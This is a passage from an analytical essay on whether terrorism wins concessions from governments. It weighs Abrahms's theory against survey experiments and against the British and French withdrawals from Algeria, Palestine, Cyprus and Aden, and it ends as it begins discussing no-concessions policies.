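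A shift of a few points in opinion matters most when the public is closely divided and a government needs its consent. A shift of 4.2 points could decide a referendum in which 48 percent would otherwise have favoured withdrawal, but not one in which only 27 percent would have. In July 2024, the Knesset voted by 68 to 9 to reject a Palestinian state west of the Jordan River, with support from parties in both the government and the opposition. Because politicians disagreed so little, even a sizeable change in public opinion would have had few ways to affect policy.

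## Experiments on how targets read the attackers' aims

A group trying to coerce a government has to convince it that the attacks will continue if it refuses and stop if it gives way. Killing civilians may make the threat more believable but the promise less so. Abrahms thinks terrorism fails because people who see a group kill civilians conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated aims, and so don't expect any concession to satisfy it. In the attrition model, that belief would lower q, the chance that a concession stops the attacks.

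### Reading a purpose from an effect

Abrahms bases his explanation on correspondent inference theory, which the social psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s to explain how people infer each other's motives. Jones gave the example of a boy who sees his mother close a door. The room becomes quieter, so he concludes that she wanted quiet, though she might have been stopping a draught. An act has high correspondence when observers infer its purpose directly from its effect. It has low correspondence when they think the effect was unintended or that circumstances explain the act.

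The immediate effects of a bombing are deaths, fear, economic damage and often new limits on civil liberties. Abrahms argues that people mistake these effects for the group's purpose and overlook its demands. This can explain why terrorism fails only if attacks on civilians change what people think the group wants and that belief stops the government from conceding.

### Russia, the United States and Israel

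Abrahms supports the theory with three cases. In September 1999, three bombs at apartment buildings in Moscow and the southern Russian city of Volgodonsk killed 229 people, and the Kremlin quickly blamed Chechen separatists. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, about 70 percent of Russians had opposed the fighting, and the government had agreed to a settlement that gave Chechnya near independence. After the bombings, only 15 percent thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, and Russians were almost twice as likely to name motives such as killing Russians or spreading chaos. Russians had once preferred an independent Chechnya to continued war by two to one, but they now preferred war by the same ratio.

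One poll Abrahms cites fits his theory particularly well. It found that 71 percent of Russians supported trading land for peace, but most thought the Chechens couldn't be trusted to keep such a deal, and the most common reason they gave was terrorism. However, that poll dates from November 2002, a month after Chechen gunmen seized a Moscow theatre, and the poll on motives dates from September 2000, after a year of renewed war. Chechen-led fighters had invaded the neighbouring republic of Dagestan a month before the apartment bombings, which gave Russians another reason to think that independence wouldn't satisfy them. And in June 1995, Chechen fighters took hundreds of hostages at a hospital in Budyonnovsk, and more than 100 people died. Russia responded by agreeing to a ceasefire and talks.

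After September 11, President George W. Bush said the attackers wanted the American economy to stop and wanted Americans to stop flying. Al-Qaeda's demands concerned American troops in the Persian Gulf and American support for Israel and certain Muslim governments. Only 15 percent of Americans in one poll thought their country's foreign policy was partly responsible for the attacks. When a reporter asked Bush in October 2001 whether al-Qaeda had also sent letters containing anthrax, he had no direct evidence, but said that both sets of attacks aimed to disrupt the American way of life. (The FBI later concluded that an American government scientist had sent the letters.)

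This is a good example of someone inferring a motive from an effect, but it doesn't show that the inference changed American policy. Abrahms accepts that the United States would never have met all of al-Qaeda's demands, and he takes no position on whether meeting them would have ended the violence. If the violence would have continued anyway, Americans could have been wrong about al-Qaeda's motives and still right to think that concessions wouldn't stop it.

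The last case is the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987. It had killed 20 Israeli civilians by January 1991, and only 15 percent of Palestinian demonstrations were violent. Yet in a survey analysed by Edy Kaufman, 80 percent of Israelis thought the Palestinians' methods were mainly violent, and 66 percent thought the uprising was directed against Israel's existence rather than its control of the West Bank and Gaza. Kaufman found that Israelis who saw the methods as violent were more likely to think the aim was to destroy Israel, whatever their political affiliation.

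Kaufman's result is useful because it connects the two beliefs in the same people. But people who already thought the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel may have noticed the violence more. Israel also agreed to the Oslo Accords in 1993, a decision Abrahms attributes to American pressure and worries about population growth in the territories.

Abrahms chose cases in which the target had misread the group's aims and become less willing to concede as a result. These cases illustrate how his explanation could work, but they can't show how often it applies.

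### Conceding when the attacks stop

*The Credibility Paradox* (Abrahms, 2013) tested the idea with an experiment on a national sample of American adults. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic* (2013), reports a mental shortcut that undermines the coercive value of escalation. If Abrahms is right, bargaining theory overestimates what groups gain from violence because it treats escalation as proof of resolve and leaves out what else people infer from it.

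In a conference paper, *The Domestic Politics of Coercive Terrorism*, Gottfried (2013) surveyed 1,000 adults in Lebanon and 2,794 in the United States. All of them read about a car bomb that killed 10 people in their own country. A group with possible links to al-Qaeda threatened more attacks unless the government released one of the group's leaders from prison. Gottfried kept this demand the same but randomly varied whether the government released him, whether the group carried out nine more attacks that killed 100 people within a year, and whether the political opposition praised or criticised the government's response.

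| What the government did | What the group did next | Approved of the leader, Lebanon | Approved of the leader, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | No more attacks | 78.5% | 82.1% |
| Refused | Nine more attacks | 64.3% | 68.8% |
| Released the prisoner | No more attacks | 33% | 33.8% |
| Released the prisoner | Nine more attacks | 13.5% | 20.9% |

Leaders were about twice as popular when they refused and the group killed another 100 people as when they conceded and the attacks stopped. A leader who cared only about approval would therefore refuse even if conceding were certain to stop the attacks (q = 1).

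This fits poorly with Abrahms's explanation. If people object to concessions mainly because they expect the attacks to continue, they should object much less when they learn that the attacks stopped. In the United States, the leader lost about 48 points for conceding, whether or not there were more attacks. In Lebanon, the leader lost about 46 points when the attacks stopped and 51 when they continued.

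Respondents could still have feared attacks after the first year, especially with the group's leader free. They might also have judged the decision by what the government could have known at the time. And because every version began with the same car bomb, the experiment measures how unpopular conceding is but can't show whether people would have been more willing to release the prisoner if the group had attacked an army base instead of civilians.

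When a concession stopped the attacks, praise from the opposition raised the leader's approval from 24 to 43 percent in Lebanon and from 27 to 39 percent in the United States. Even then, the leader was much less popular than one who had refused and faced more attacks. In Lebanon, the opposition lost support by praising the concession, so it had little reason to do so.

A prisoner's release is a small demand compared with giving up a holy city or ancestral land. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented Israelis and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals over issues that many of them considered sacred. Among those who did, offers of material benefits increased support for violent opposition to a deal, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced it. The experiments concerned compromise rather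 than terrorism, but people who won't trade something sacred for money may also refuse to give it up to avoid harm, whatever they believe about the attackers' aims.

### The same cause with different tactics

To find out how violence affects support for concessions, researchers need to keep the cause constant and vary the tactics. Epicenter's *Banners, Barricades, and Bombs* describes an experiment in which Connor Huff and Dominika Kruszewska surveyed about 2,000 Polish adults on how the government should respond to organisations that held demonstrations, occupied buildings or public spaces, or used bombs. They chose Poland because people there were less likely to have firm views about such groups. Respondents were about 30 percent less likely to support negotiations with organisations that used bombs than with those that staged occupations.

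The results were mixed on whether respondents wanted to give bombers fewer concessions once talks had begun. If respondents thought the bombers wanted to destroy the country, we would expect them to oppose concessions at least as strongly as talks. The pattern looks more like support for a rule against talking to bombers. Huff and Kruszewska suggest that bombs may, more than other violent tactics, make people think of an organisation as terrorist. They also compare bombing with largely nonviolent tactics, while Abrahms's theory is about the difference between killing civilians and killing soldiers.

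Lupu and Wallace (2024), in *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, studied public opinion in countries that might intervene in a foreign war. In 2019, they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, France and Britain. Respondents read about a foreign rebel group that wanted either to secede or to overthrow its government, and that was either following or violating international laws on how to fight. The survey had explained these laws with examples such as attacks on civilians, abuse of prisoners and land mines.

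| | Approval of rebels who violated the laws (0 to 1) | Approval of rebels who followed them (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Britain | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The effect was similar for secessionists and for rebels who wanted to overthrow the government. In a smaller American survey in 2024, following the laws raised approval from 0.46 to 0.57. These results support Stanton's view that rebels can win foreign sympathy by sparing civilians, although the difference could come from approval of restraint as well as disapproval of violations.

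Lupu and Wallace also asked why approval changed. Respondents' views of the morality of the rebels' conduct and its effect on the rebels' reputation explained more of the difference than their views of the legitimacy of the rebels' aims, which had no statistically significant role in the American sample. This suggests that moral disapproval matters more than beliefs about aims, although the approval question was about how the rebels were fighting, so answers about the morality of their conduct were bound to correlate closely with approval. People can also consider an aim illegitimate without thinking that the group is lying about it.

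Arves, Cunningham and McCulloch (2019), in *Rebel Tactics and External Public Opinion*, ran two experiments covering six kinds of behaviour, from hunger strikes and blockades to terrorism. Terrorism substantially reduced foreign support for the rebels, while holding elections alongside peaceful protests increased it. More recently, two cross-national experiments by Cebul and Pinckney, in *Nonviolent alternatives reduce external support for rebel groups*, indicate that support for violent rebels falls when a nonviolent movement exists alongside them. People therefore seem to judge violence by whether the group had another option as well as by the harm it does.

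### Anger, deterrence and reasonable suspicion

Misreading the aims of a group that kills civilians is only one reason people might oppose concessions to it. They might be angry and want the group punished, or want to discourage other groups from trying the same thing. They might also suspect, correctly, that concessions won't satisfy the group.

Gottfried's results fit anger and deterrence better than a fear that the attacks will continue. Someone who wants to punish the group or discourage imitators has reason to oppose a concession even if it would end the attacks. His experiments can't distinguish between the two motives. A version in which the concession stayed secret could help separate them, because other groups wouldn't learn from it, but an angry respondent would still object.

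It is harder to say whether people are right to suspect maximalist aims. On Abrahms's own list, 64 percent of the aims held by groups that mainly attacked civilians were maximalist, compared with 60 percent of aims overall. Suspicion would be reasonable, but mostly because such aims are common across the whole list.

Studies of how groups choose their tactics also suggest that attacks on civilians are an unreliable guide to aims. *Extremism and Terrorism* finds that secessionist rebels are no more likely to use terrorism than rebels who want something less, such as autonomy. *Do the Means Match the Ends* names the Tamil Tigers, who wanted territory, among the groups that attacked trains and markets to kill large numbers of people. (Abrahms classes them as mainly attacking military targets.)

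But a government that understands a group's aims can still doubt that a concession will end the violence, because a group that sincerely wants only one province may split or break a ceasefire.

A more direct test would vary both the victims and the group's record of keeping promises. Suppose 50 percent of respondents would grant a demand after an attack on soldiers, but only 30 percent would after an attack on civilians. Some respondents could also read that the group had kept every previous ceasefire. If this closed the gap, distrust of the group's promises would explain the gap. If support after attacks on civilians stayed near 30 percent, anger or deterrence would be a more likely explanation. Asking respondents what they thought the group wanted would then show whether their distrust came from the inference Abrahms describes.

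### From respondents to cabinets

Respondents spend a few minutes on an invented conflict and don't have to live with the result. A cabinet has intelligence reports and can make a small concession first to see whether the attacks stop, so ministers may estimate q better than the public does. In the African wars that Thomas studied, governments were more likely to talk to groups after terrorist attacks, whereas the Polish respondents were less willing to see their government negotiate with bombers. Part of the reason may be that the African governments couldn't easily defeat the rebels, and many governments had less to fear from voters.

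Survey experiments are probably better at showing how much a concession would hurt a government politically than at predicting whether the government will make one. Gottfried's respondents knew exactly what the group had demanded and what it received, but in practice leaders can describe a concession as something else. Reagan called the Marines' departure from Beirut in February 1984 a redeployment, and he won 49 of the 50 states that November.

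People who think well of a group also don't necessarily support military action to help it. In the United States, support for intervening militarily on the rebels' side rose from 8.5 to 16 percent when the rebels followed the laws of war, but most Americans still didn't want to send troops.

Abrahms argues that governments harden much as publics do. In 2014, the jihadist group Islamic State beheaded the American journalist James Foley and said it wanted the United States to end its military operations in Iraq. President Barack Obama stepped up the air campaign and extended it to Syria. Jordan intensified its bombing after the group burned a captured Jordanian fighter pilot to death in a cage. Neither government gave in, but it isn't clear from their decisions whether they misread Islamic State's aims, were angry or had good reason to think it wouldn't stop. The pilot's killing also hardened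 a government even though he was not a civilian.

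## Algeria, Palestine, Cyprus and Aden

Armed groups have sometimes outlasted governments that refused to give in. Britain left Palestine in 1948, most of Cyprus in 1960 and Aden in 1967, and France left Algeria in 1962, each time after a group had killed soldiers, officials and civilians. An essay republished by Strategic Study India (2015) counts Algeria and Cyprus among terrorism's victories and argues that a few such exceptions may matter more than the rule that terrorism fails.

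Most counts of outcomes leave out these cases. Pape's campaigns begin in 1980, Fortna's wars were active after 1989, and Abrahms's 28 groups all survived into this century. Even Jones and Libicki's list starts in 1968, about a month after the last British troops left Aden.

In *Terrorism as a strategy of insurgency*, Merari argues that these omissions matter a great deal. He says that among groups relying mainly on terrorism, only some anticolonial ones have fully achieved their goals, and he names EOKA in Cyprus, the FLN in Algeria and the Mau Mau in Kenya. He attributes their success to the fact that a colony usually matters far more to the insurgents than to the government ruling it. When V is low, even a modest C is enough to reverse the inequality pV > C.

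To test this explanation, we need to know whom each group mostly attacked, what it demanded and received, why ministers said they were withdrawing from the territory, and what other pressures they faced to leave.

### Algeria

French law treated northern Algeria as part of France. About a million Europeans lived there among some nine million Muslims. According to *National Independence Movements*, the settlers opposed every nationalist demand. On 31 October 1954, the National Liberation Front (FLN) published a leaflet announcing a war for independence, and its fighters attacked police posts and barracks that night. François Mitterrand, the French interior minister, responded that Algeria was France.

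The FLN's leaders at first told their men to spare European civilians. On 20 August 1955, a regional commander abandoned this rule, and FLN fighters and villagers around the port of Philippeville killed 123 people, 71 of them Europeans. In reprisal, French troops and armed settlers killed 1,273 Muslims by the French government's count and 12,000 by the FLN's.

This fits the theory of provocation, because Muslim moderates soon moved towards the FLN. That September, 61 elected Muslim politicians, many of whom had worked with the French, rejected closer integration with France and declared that most Algerians supported the national idea. Ferhat Abbas, the best-known moderate, joined the FLN in 1956. But the FLN had murdered Abbas's nephew, a city councillor, on the day of the Philippeville killings, and it threatened other moderates. Some of them may have changed sides out of fear of the FLN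 rather than anger at the French.

Most of the civilians the FLN killed were Muslims. Merari, citing the historian Alistair Horne, reports at least 6,352 Muslims (86 percent) and 1,035 Europeans killed in the first two and a half years of the war. In 1955 the FLN forbade Muslims to smoke and cut the lips of people who disobeyed, apparently just to show that it could enforce an order. In May 1957 its fighters killed about 300 people near the village of Melouza, where a rival nationalist movement had support. These killings put little direct pressure on Paris, but they helped make the FLN the only group France could negotiate with when it wanted to.

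The best-known attacks took place in the city of Algiers. In June 1956, France guillotined two FLN prisoners, and FLN gunmen shot 49 civilians there within a few days. In August, European extremists bombed the old Muslim quarter and killed about 70 people. On 30 September, the FLN bombed two cafés popular with young Europeans, killing three people and wounding dozens. The following January, the government gave General Jacques Massu's paratroopers police powers in the city. By October they had captured or killed the leaders of the bombing network, and the bombings had almost stopped.

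The FLN lost the Battle of Algiers, as the events of 1957 became known. But French paratroopers had routinely tortured suspects, and Paul Teitgen, the senior official in charge of the city's police, counted 3,024 prisoners who had disappeared. He resigned, and the revelations turned many people in France against the war. Lieutenant Colonel Millen, an American army officer who compared Algeria with Vietnam and Nicaragua, argues that the governments in all three unintentionally strengthened the revolutionaries.

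The FLN may have wanted this reaction. History News Network's *What Terrorists Have Learned from One Another* describes Algerian nationalists as following the strategy of the Irgun, a Jewish group in Palestine, by provoking the security forces in order to turn the population against those forces.

The scandal over torture did not by itself make France leave Algeria. France kept about 400,000 troops there. In May 1958, settlers and army officers who feared that Paris would negotiate rebelled and brought down the government. They helped return Charles de Gaulle to power, expecting him to keep Algeria French. In 1959 the army badly weakened the FLN's forces inside the country, yet that September de Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination.

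France was therefore conceding while it was winning militarily. De Gaulle explained why at a press conference in April 1961, saying that Algeria cost France more than it brought in and that decolonisation was in France's interest. He wanted France to have a modern, nuclear-armed military and a leading role in Europe, and the war stood in the way of both. In the formula, C was high and V had fallen, even though p, the chance of keeping Algeria by fighting on, was still considerable.

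France also faced pressures unrelated to the café bombings. In February 1958, French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, near an FLN base, and killed about 70 people. The United States and Britain then stepped in as mediators. In December 1960, large crowds of Muslims carrying FLN flags demonstrated in Algiers during a visit by de Gaulle, which made it hard to believe that most Algerians would choose to stay with France. A month later, three-quarters of those who voted in a referendum approved self-determination.

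France and the FLN signed the Évian Accords on 18 March 1962. The FLN won independence for the whole of Algeria, including the Sahara and its oil, which France had tried to keep. France could use a naval base for 15 years and its nuclear test sites for five. About 25,000 French soldiers had died, and the FLN had killed roughly 2,800 European civilians. Most historians' estimates of Muslim deaths run from about 250,000 to 400,000, compared with the official Algerian figure of 1.5 million.

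Settlers and renegade officers also tried to coerce France, but into staying. Their Secret Army Organisation (OAS) killed around 2,000 people in 1961 and 1962, most of them Muslim civilians. It killed far more civilians in Algiers than the FLN's bombers had in 1956 and 1957, but France still left. Conceding to the OAS would have meant continuing an expensive war, which would have hurt the government more than the attacks did. This suggests that de Gaulle's government was responding to the overall burden of staying, not simply to whoever killed civilians.

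### Palestine

Britain had governed Palestine since the First World War, from 1923 under a mandate from the League of Nations. In February 1944 the Irgun, led by Menachem Begin, announced a revolt against the British. Lehi, a smaller group that the British called the Stern Gang, was already fighting British rule. Both groups wanted a Jewish state, and the Irgun claimed land on both sides of the Jordan River. Most Jews in Palestine instead supported the Jewish Agency, whose militia, the Haganah, was much larger. The Haganah helped the British hunt Irgun members in 1944 and 1945, then fought alongside the Irgun until August 1946.

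The two groups mostly attacked police stations, army camps, railways and government offices. According to a review in History News Network, they killed about 140 British soldiers and police officers from 1944 to 1947, and dozens of civilian bystanders. The Irgun also bombed Arab markets and crowds in the late 1930s, and again from December 1947. Those attacks killed hundreds of civilians and were plainly terrorism, but they were meant to hurt and frighten Arabs rather than to drive out the British.

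The bombing of the King David Hotel in Jerusalem on 22 July 1946 is difficult to classify because the hotel contained the headquarters of the British administration and army, but most of the 92 dead were Arab, British and Jewish civilians, according to Magia do Real's *'Anonymous Soldiers,' by Bruce Hoffman* (2015). The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman (2020) notes that one of the dead was an Irgun fighter. The others included 16 soldiers and police officers, 21 senior officials, and 49 clerks, typists, hotel workers and other junior staff.

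According to a plaque at the hotel, the Irgun telephoned warnings 25 minutes before the explosion. British representatives denied this, and added that a warning would not have excused the bombers. A warning would make an attack on a headquarters closer to sabotage than to mass murder. Under Abrahms's rule, the bombing would probably count as an attack on a military or official target with or without a warning, regardless of the victims' occupations.

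The Irgun's bombing of the King David Hotel in July 1946, the deadliest attack of the revolt, didn't bring the British any nearer to leaving that summer. The Jewish Agency condemned it, and it led the Haganah, the Irgun's most powerful partner, to end their alliance within weeks.

In February 1947, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, announced that Britain would refer Palestine to the United Nations. He said this was mainly because Britain could not find terms that both Jews and Arabs would accept. In July, the Irgun hanged two British sergeants in retaliation for the execution of three of its members, and the hangings caused anti-Jewish riots in several British cities. The cabinet decided to withdraw in September, after a UN committee had recommended ending the mandate.

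Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, gave the prime minister a franker explanation in August. He wrote that Britain was losing men and money in Palestine, and that the territory had no real strategic value because it was impossible to have "a secure base on top of a wasps' nest". This is good evidence that the violence had an effect, since Dalton was not writing for the public. But he was also responsible for the budget when Britain was running out of dollars.

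The Foreign Office and the Colonial Office gave the official account in a statement on 15 May 1948, the day the mandate ended. The Jerusalem Post describes it as a review of British policy and of the obstacles to setting up self-government. The two departments reported that 84,000 troops had failed to keep order against a campaign of terrorism, that 338 British subjects had died since the Second World War, and that the garrison had cost £100 million. The deaths include those in the last months of the mandate, when Jews and Arabs were already at war. The departments added that more British lives would be lost to no purpose, since Britain didn't intend to enforce the UN's plan to partition Palestine.

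Britain was poorly placed to hold Palestine. It depended on an American loan, and President Harry Truman was pressing it to admit 100,000 Jewish refugees to Palestine. American Jewish World's *Anonymous Soldiers* puts the garrison at 100,000 men, a tenth of Britain's remaining armed forces. In the week that Bevin turned to the UN, the government also told Washington that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey, and announced that it would leave India, which removed one of the main reasons for holding bases along the route there.

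In a passage that The Jerusalem Post quotes, Hoffman concludes that the Irgun hastened and profoundly affected the British government's decisions, though he doesn't claim that it won alone. That seems right, as long as some of the credit also goes to attacks on soldiers, to the Haganah and to the ships full of refugees that the British navy had to turn back. The Irgun got the British departure it wanted, but the new Jewish state covered only part of the land the Irgun claimed, and was governed by rivals who kept Begin out of power until 1977.

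### Cyprus

EOKA, the National Organisation of Cypriot Fighters, is the clearest case of a group that got its enemy to leave without getting what it wanted. The Contested Histories Initiative's *Georgios Grivas Statue in Limassol* explains that EOKA sought *enosis*, the union of Cyprus with Greece, despite the objections of the Turkish Cypriots, who made up nearly a fifth of the population. Georgios Grivas, a retired Greek army officer, led the fighters, and Archbishop Makarios III was the movement's political leader.

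In July 1954 a British minister, answering a question about Cyprus, told Parliament that some territories could never expect to be fully independent. EOKA began bombing government buildings on 1 April 1955. By the colonial authorities' figures, it killed about 100 British servicemen, 50 police officers and more than 200 civilians over the next four years.

Most of the civilians EOKA killed were Greek Cypriots whom it accused of informing or opposing it, including supporters of the left. In May 1958, for example, its men beat to death Savvas Menicou, a 50-year-old labourer. The narrower definitions of terrorism exclude selective killings like this, as they do in civil wars. These killings kept Greek Cypriots from helping the police, but they gave British voters little reason to fear for their own safety. EOKA also killed some British civilians, but far more soldiers. Abrahms, who counts police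 forces among the targets of guerrillas, would probably class EOKA as a guerrilla group, whereas Merari calls it a terrorist one.

The British deported Makarios in March 1956 and sent about 30,000 troops to Cyprus. That November, Britain tried and failed to recapture the Suez Canal. According to the Cyprus Mail, the island's importance rose sharply after the loss of Suez, but London came to believe it could manage with bases on Cyprus instead of using the whole island as a base. This change suddenly made V, the value of what Britain would give up, much smaller.

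British ministers also worried about Greece and Turkey, fellow NATO members that were close to fighting each other over Cyprus. Turkish Cypriots formed their own underground organisation, the TMT, to demand partition. In the summer of 1958, violence between the two communities killed more than 100 people.

Greece and Turkey drafted the settlement at Zurich in February 1959, and Britain accepted it in London the same month. Cyprus became independent on 16 August 1960. The settlement prohibited by treaty both partition and the union with Greece that EOKA had demanded. It also gave the Turkish Cypriots a veto over important decisions and left Britain with two bases covering about 3 percent of the island.

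EOKA's violence may have made this outcome more likely. It frightened Greek Cypriots out of the police, and the British replaced them largely with Turkish Cypriots. EOKA then killed some of the new officers, which helped turn a revolt against Britain into a conflict between Cypriots. Turkey would probably have opposed *enosis* anyway, since it had already stated its opposition at a conference in London five months after the first bombs. But riots and murders made it much easier to argue that the Turkish Cypriots needed protection.

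Merari nevertheless lists EOKA among the groups that fully accomplished their goal, which is true only if the goal was to end British rule. Grivas still wanted *enosis* and started a second organisation in 1971 to fight for it. Its members took part in the coup of July 1974 that led Turkey to invade.

### Aden

Britain had held the port of Aden since 1839 and had its main Middle East military headquarters there. In 1963 it joined Aden to a federation of neighbouring sheikhdoms. That October the National Liberation Front (NLF), backed by Egypt, began a revolt in the mountains, and it soon moved into the city. It wanted to expel the British and remove the federation's rulers.

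Its main targets in Aden were British soldiers and Arab officers in the police intelligence branch, but it and other groups killed civilians too. A grenade thrown at a children's party in December 1964 killed a teenage girl, and in September 1965 gunmen shot Sir Arthur Charles, the speaker of Aden's legislature. Britain suspended the constitution later that month.

Britain's Conservative government had already announced in July 1964 that South Arabia would be independent by 1968, though it meant to keep the base in Aden. The Labour government that followed wanted to cut defence spending, and in its February 1966 defence review it announced that it would give up the base as well, saying it would not be appropriate to keep facilities in South Arabia after independence. The federation's rulers, who had relied on a promise of British protection, learned that they wouldn't get it.

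If the groups had been fighting only to make Britain go, the violence should have fallen after this. Instead it rose enormously.

| Year | Violent incidents in Aden, by British figures |
|---|---|
| 1964 | 36 |
| 1965 | 286 |
| 1966 | About 500 |
| 1967, to October | About 2,900 |

Roughly nine in ten of these incidents came after the start of 1966. About 90 British servicemen died in the whole conflict, around half of them in 1967. On 20 June that year, after a mutiny among local troops, gunmen killed more than 20 soldiers.

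By then the groups were fighting over who would rule. Egypt had pushed the NLF to merge with other nationalists in the Front for the Liberation of Occupied South Yemen (FLOSY), but the NLF broke away at the end of 1966. Each side could win support by appearing to have driven out the British, as in the outbidding strategy that Kydd and Walter describe. Each also murdered members of the other. The announcement also ruined British intelligence, because anyone who helped the police in 1967 could expect to be living under the NLF or FLOSY by 1968.

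After its defeat by Israel in June 1967, Egypt agreed to withdraw its army from Yemen, and FLOSY lost its protector. The NLF overran the sheikhdoms, won the support of the local army, and defeated FLOSY in street fighting in November. British officials, who had expected to hand power to the federation, negotiated with the NLF in Geneva instead. The last British troops left on 29 November 1967.

The violence of 1966 and 1967 can't have caused a decision that ministers had already announced, though it did help determine who took over. Earlier attacks may have contributed to the loss of the base, because a base in a hostile city needs many soldiers to guard it, but there is much more direct evidence that the cost of defence was a motive. Two months after leaving Aden, and following a devaluation of the pound, the government announced that it would also withdraw from the Persian Gulf, where it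 faced no comparable campaign.

### Guerrilla successes or terrorist ones

Abrahms counts cases like these as guerrilla victories, and he applies this view to the Irgun and the ANC in his chapter *Terrorism Success Stories Revisited*. In a forum on one of his books (Wirtz, Crenshaw and Cronin 2021, *Forum 27 (2021) on Max Abrahms. Rules for Rebels*), Audrey Kurth Cronin calls this a great point. She herself concludes from his examples that successful groups become strong enough to move from terrorism to insurgency or civil resistance.

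His argument is persuasive for the Irgun and Lehi's campaign against Britain, and fairly persuasive for EOKA and the NLF. These groups put pressure on Britain mainly by attacking its soldiers, its police and the people who worked for them. His argument is weaker for Algeria. The FLN killed far more French soldiers than European civilians, but according to French figures it also killed about 16,000 Muslim civilians, and thousands more disappeared. If we classify the FLN by how many civilians and soldiers it killed, it was at least as much a terrorist group as a guerrilla one.

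Merari thinks the distinction between guerrilla warfare and terrorism is partly artificial, because insurgents who fight mainly as guerrillas also regularly use terrorism, choosing whatever seems feasible and useful at the time. The FLN could ambush patrols in the mountains, kill collaborators in villages and bomb cafés in the same month, and France eventually gave way to all of this together. Researchers who credit the ambushes and those who credit the bombs are relying on the same outcome, so the Algerian case alone cannot settle which of them is right.

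The FLN's bombing campaign in Algiers ended in defeat four and a half years before Évian, and the King David Hotel bombing came more than a year before Britain decided to leave Palestine. In both cases, the worst urban attacks on civilians first brought repression. If they contributed to the outcome, they must therefore have done so indirectly, by raising the cost of governing or by provoking conduct that embarrassed the government at home.

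### Colonies without such campaigns

The other objection is that the empires were ending anyway. The review in History News Network accepts that the terrorists in Palestine got what they wanted, but adds that the British Empire was declining everywhere after the Second World War. Fourteen French territories in Africa became independent in 1960 alone, most of them with no armed struggle under way. One way to judge the objection is to compare each territory with a similar one that had no such campaign. Kenya is in the table because Merari counts the Mau Mau as a success.

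| Territory with a campaign | End of colonial rule | Similar territory without one | End of colonial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestine | 1948 | Transjordan | 1946 |
| Algeria | 1962 | Senegal and Ivory Coast | 1960 |
| Kenya | 1963 | Tanganyika and Uganda | 1961 and 1962 |
| Cyprus | 1960 | Malta | 1964 |
| Aden | 1967 | Bahrain and Qatar | 1971 |

The European power left the more violent territory earlier in two of the five rows and later in the other three. The paired territories are only roughly comparable. Transjordan, unlike Palestine, had no conflict between two peoples over the same land, and Britain had never ruled Bahrain and Qatar as colonies, as it had Aden. Some neighbouring Gulf rulers even offered to pay for British troops to stay, but Britain still left.

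People are more likely to take up arms where the colonial power refuses to leave, so a later date of independence doesn't prove that violence delayed it. Algeria had a million European settlers and Senegal had very few, so France was likely to hold Algeria longest whatever the FLN did. Merari makes the same comparison with Tunisia, Morocco, Mali and Madagascar, which were much less painful for France to give up. Tunisia and Morocco aren't peaceful examples, however, because armed groups were active in both before their independence in 1956.

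He also suggests that the success of separatist terrorism measures how separate a territory was. This would make his theory impossible to test, because a territory's separateness would be judged by whether the group won. A test needs a measure of how much the government valued the territory before the violence began. By that standard Algeria is a hard case for his theory, because Mitterrand and nearly every other French politician in 1954 described it as part of the nation, and France still gave it up.

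Violence in some territories may also have helped others gain independence peacefully. France wanted to avoid a second Algerian war and needed its troops in Algeria, so it had good reason to make concessions in Morocco, Tunisia and West Africa. If so, comparing Algeria with its neighbours understates what the FLN achieved, although these additional gains went to other countries.

Decolonisation can easily make a defeated movement look successful, as it did in Kenya. Mau Mau fighters killed 32 European settlers and about 1,800 African civilians, and the British had largely crushed them by 1956, seven years before independence. In Malaya, Britain granted independence in 1957 to a government that went on fighting the communist insurgents, and France did much the same in Cameroon in 1960. People rarely mention Malaya and Cameroon in arguments about whether terrorism works, although insurgents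 there also killed civilians and the colonial power also left. Algeria, Palestine, Cyprus and Aden are famous partly because somebody connected with the violence could claim credit for the result.

### What the groups won

The colonial power withdrew in all four cases, but only two of the six groups achieved their main aims and took power.

| Group | Main demand | What happened | Governed afterwards? |
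|---|---|---|---|
| FLN | Independence for all of Algeria | Independence for all of Algeria | Yes |
| Irgun and Lehi | British departure and a Jewish state in all the land they claimed | British departure and a state in part of it | No |
| EOKA | Union with Greece | Independence, with union forbidden | Only as individual ministers |
| NLF | British departure and an end to the federation | Both | Yes |
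| FLOSY | The same | The same, under the NLF | No |

In each case, a distant government was spending more on soldiers than it thought the territory was worth, and it could withdraw without endangering itself. Three of the four territories also lost much of their strategic value for reasons the insurgents didn't control: Palestine because of India's independence, Cyprus because of the Suez crisis, and Aden because of defence cuts. British ministers therefore had fewer reasons to stay as the cost rose.

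France gave up Algeria, which its leaders had called part of the country, after a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Of the four cases, Algeria is the best evidence that insurgents can change a government's mind about a vital interest. But it took seven years, a guerrilla army, a rebellion by French officers and a president with the authority to overrule them. In Aden, most of the violence came after the British government had already conceded.

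## No-concessions policies and secret talks

France negotiated Algeria's independence with the FLN, and Britain negotiated Aden's with the NLF, after years of calling these groups terrorists. Many governments now have a no-concessions policy, which is a declared refusal to give terrorists or hostage-takers what they demand. Most of the evidence on whether these policies work comes from kidnappings, in which the demand is usually specific.

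Hostage-taking also differs from bombing in that kidnappers can keep their side of a deal at once by releasing the hostage, while a group that bombs buses can only promise to stop. The main objection to paying is therefore that it may encourage more kidnappings.

### The case for refusing

The argument for refusing concessions is that kidnapping is risky, and kidnappers who are certain that nobody will pay have nothing to gain from taking the risk. War on the Rocks quotes Reagan making a version of this argument in 1985, when he said that "America will never make concessions to terrorists" because concessions would only invite more terrorism.

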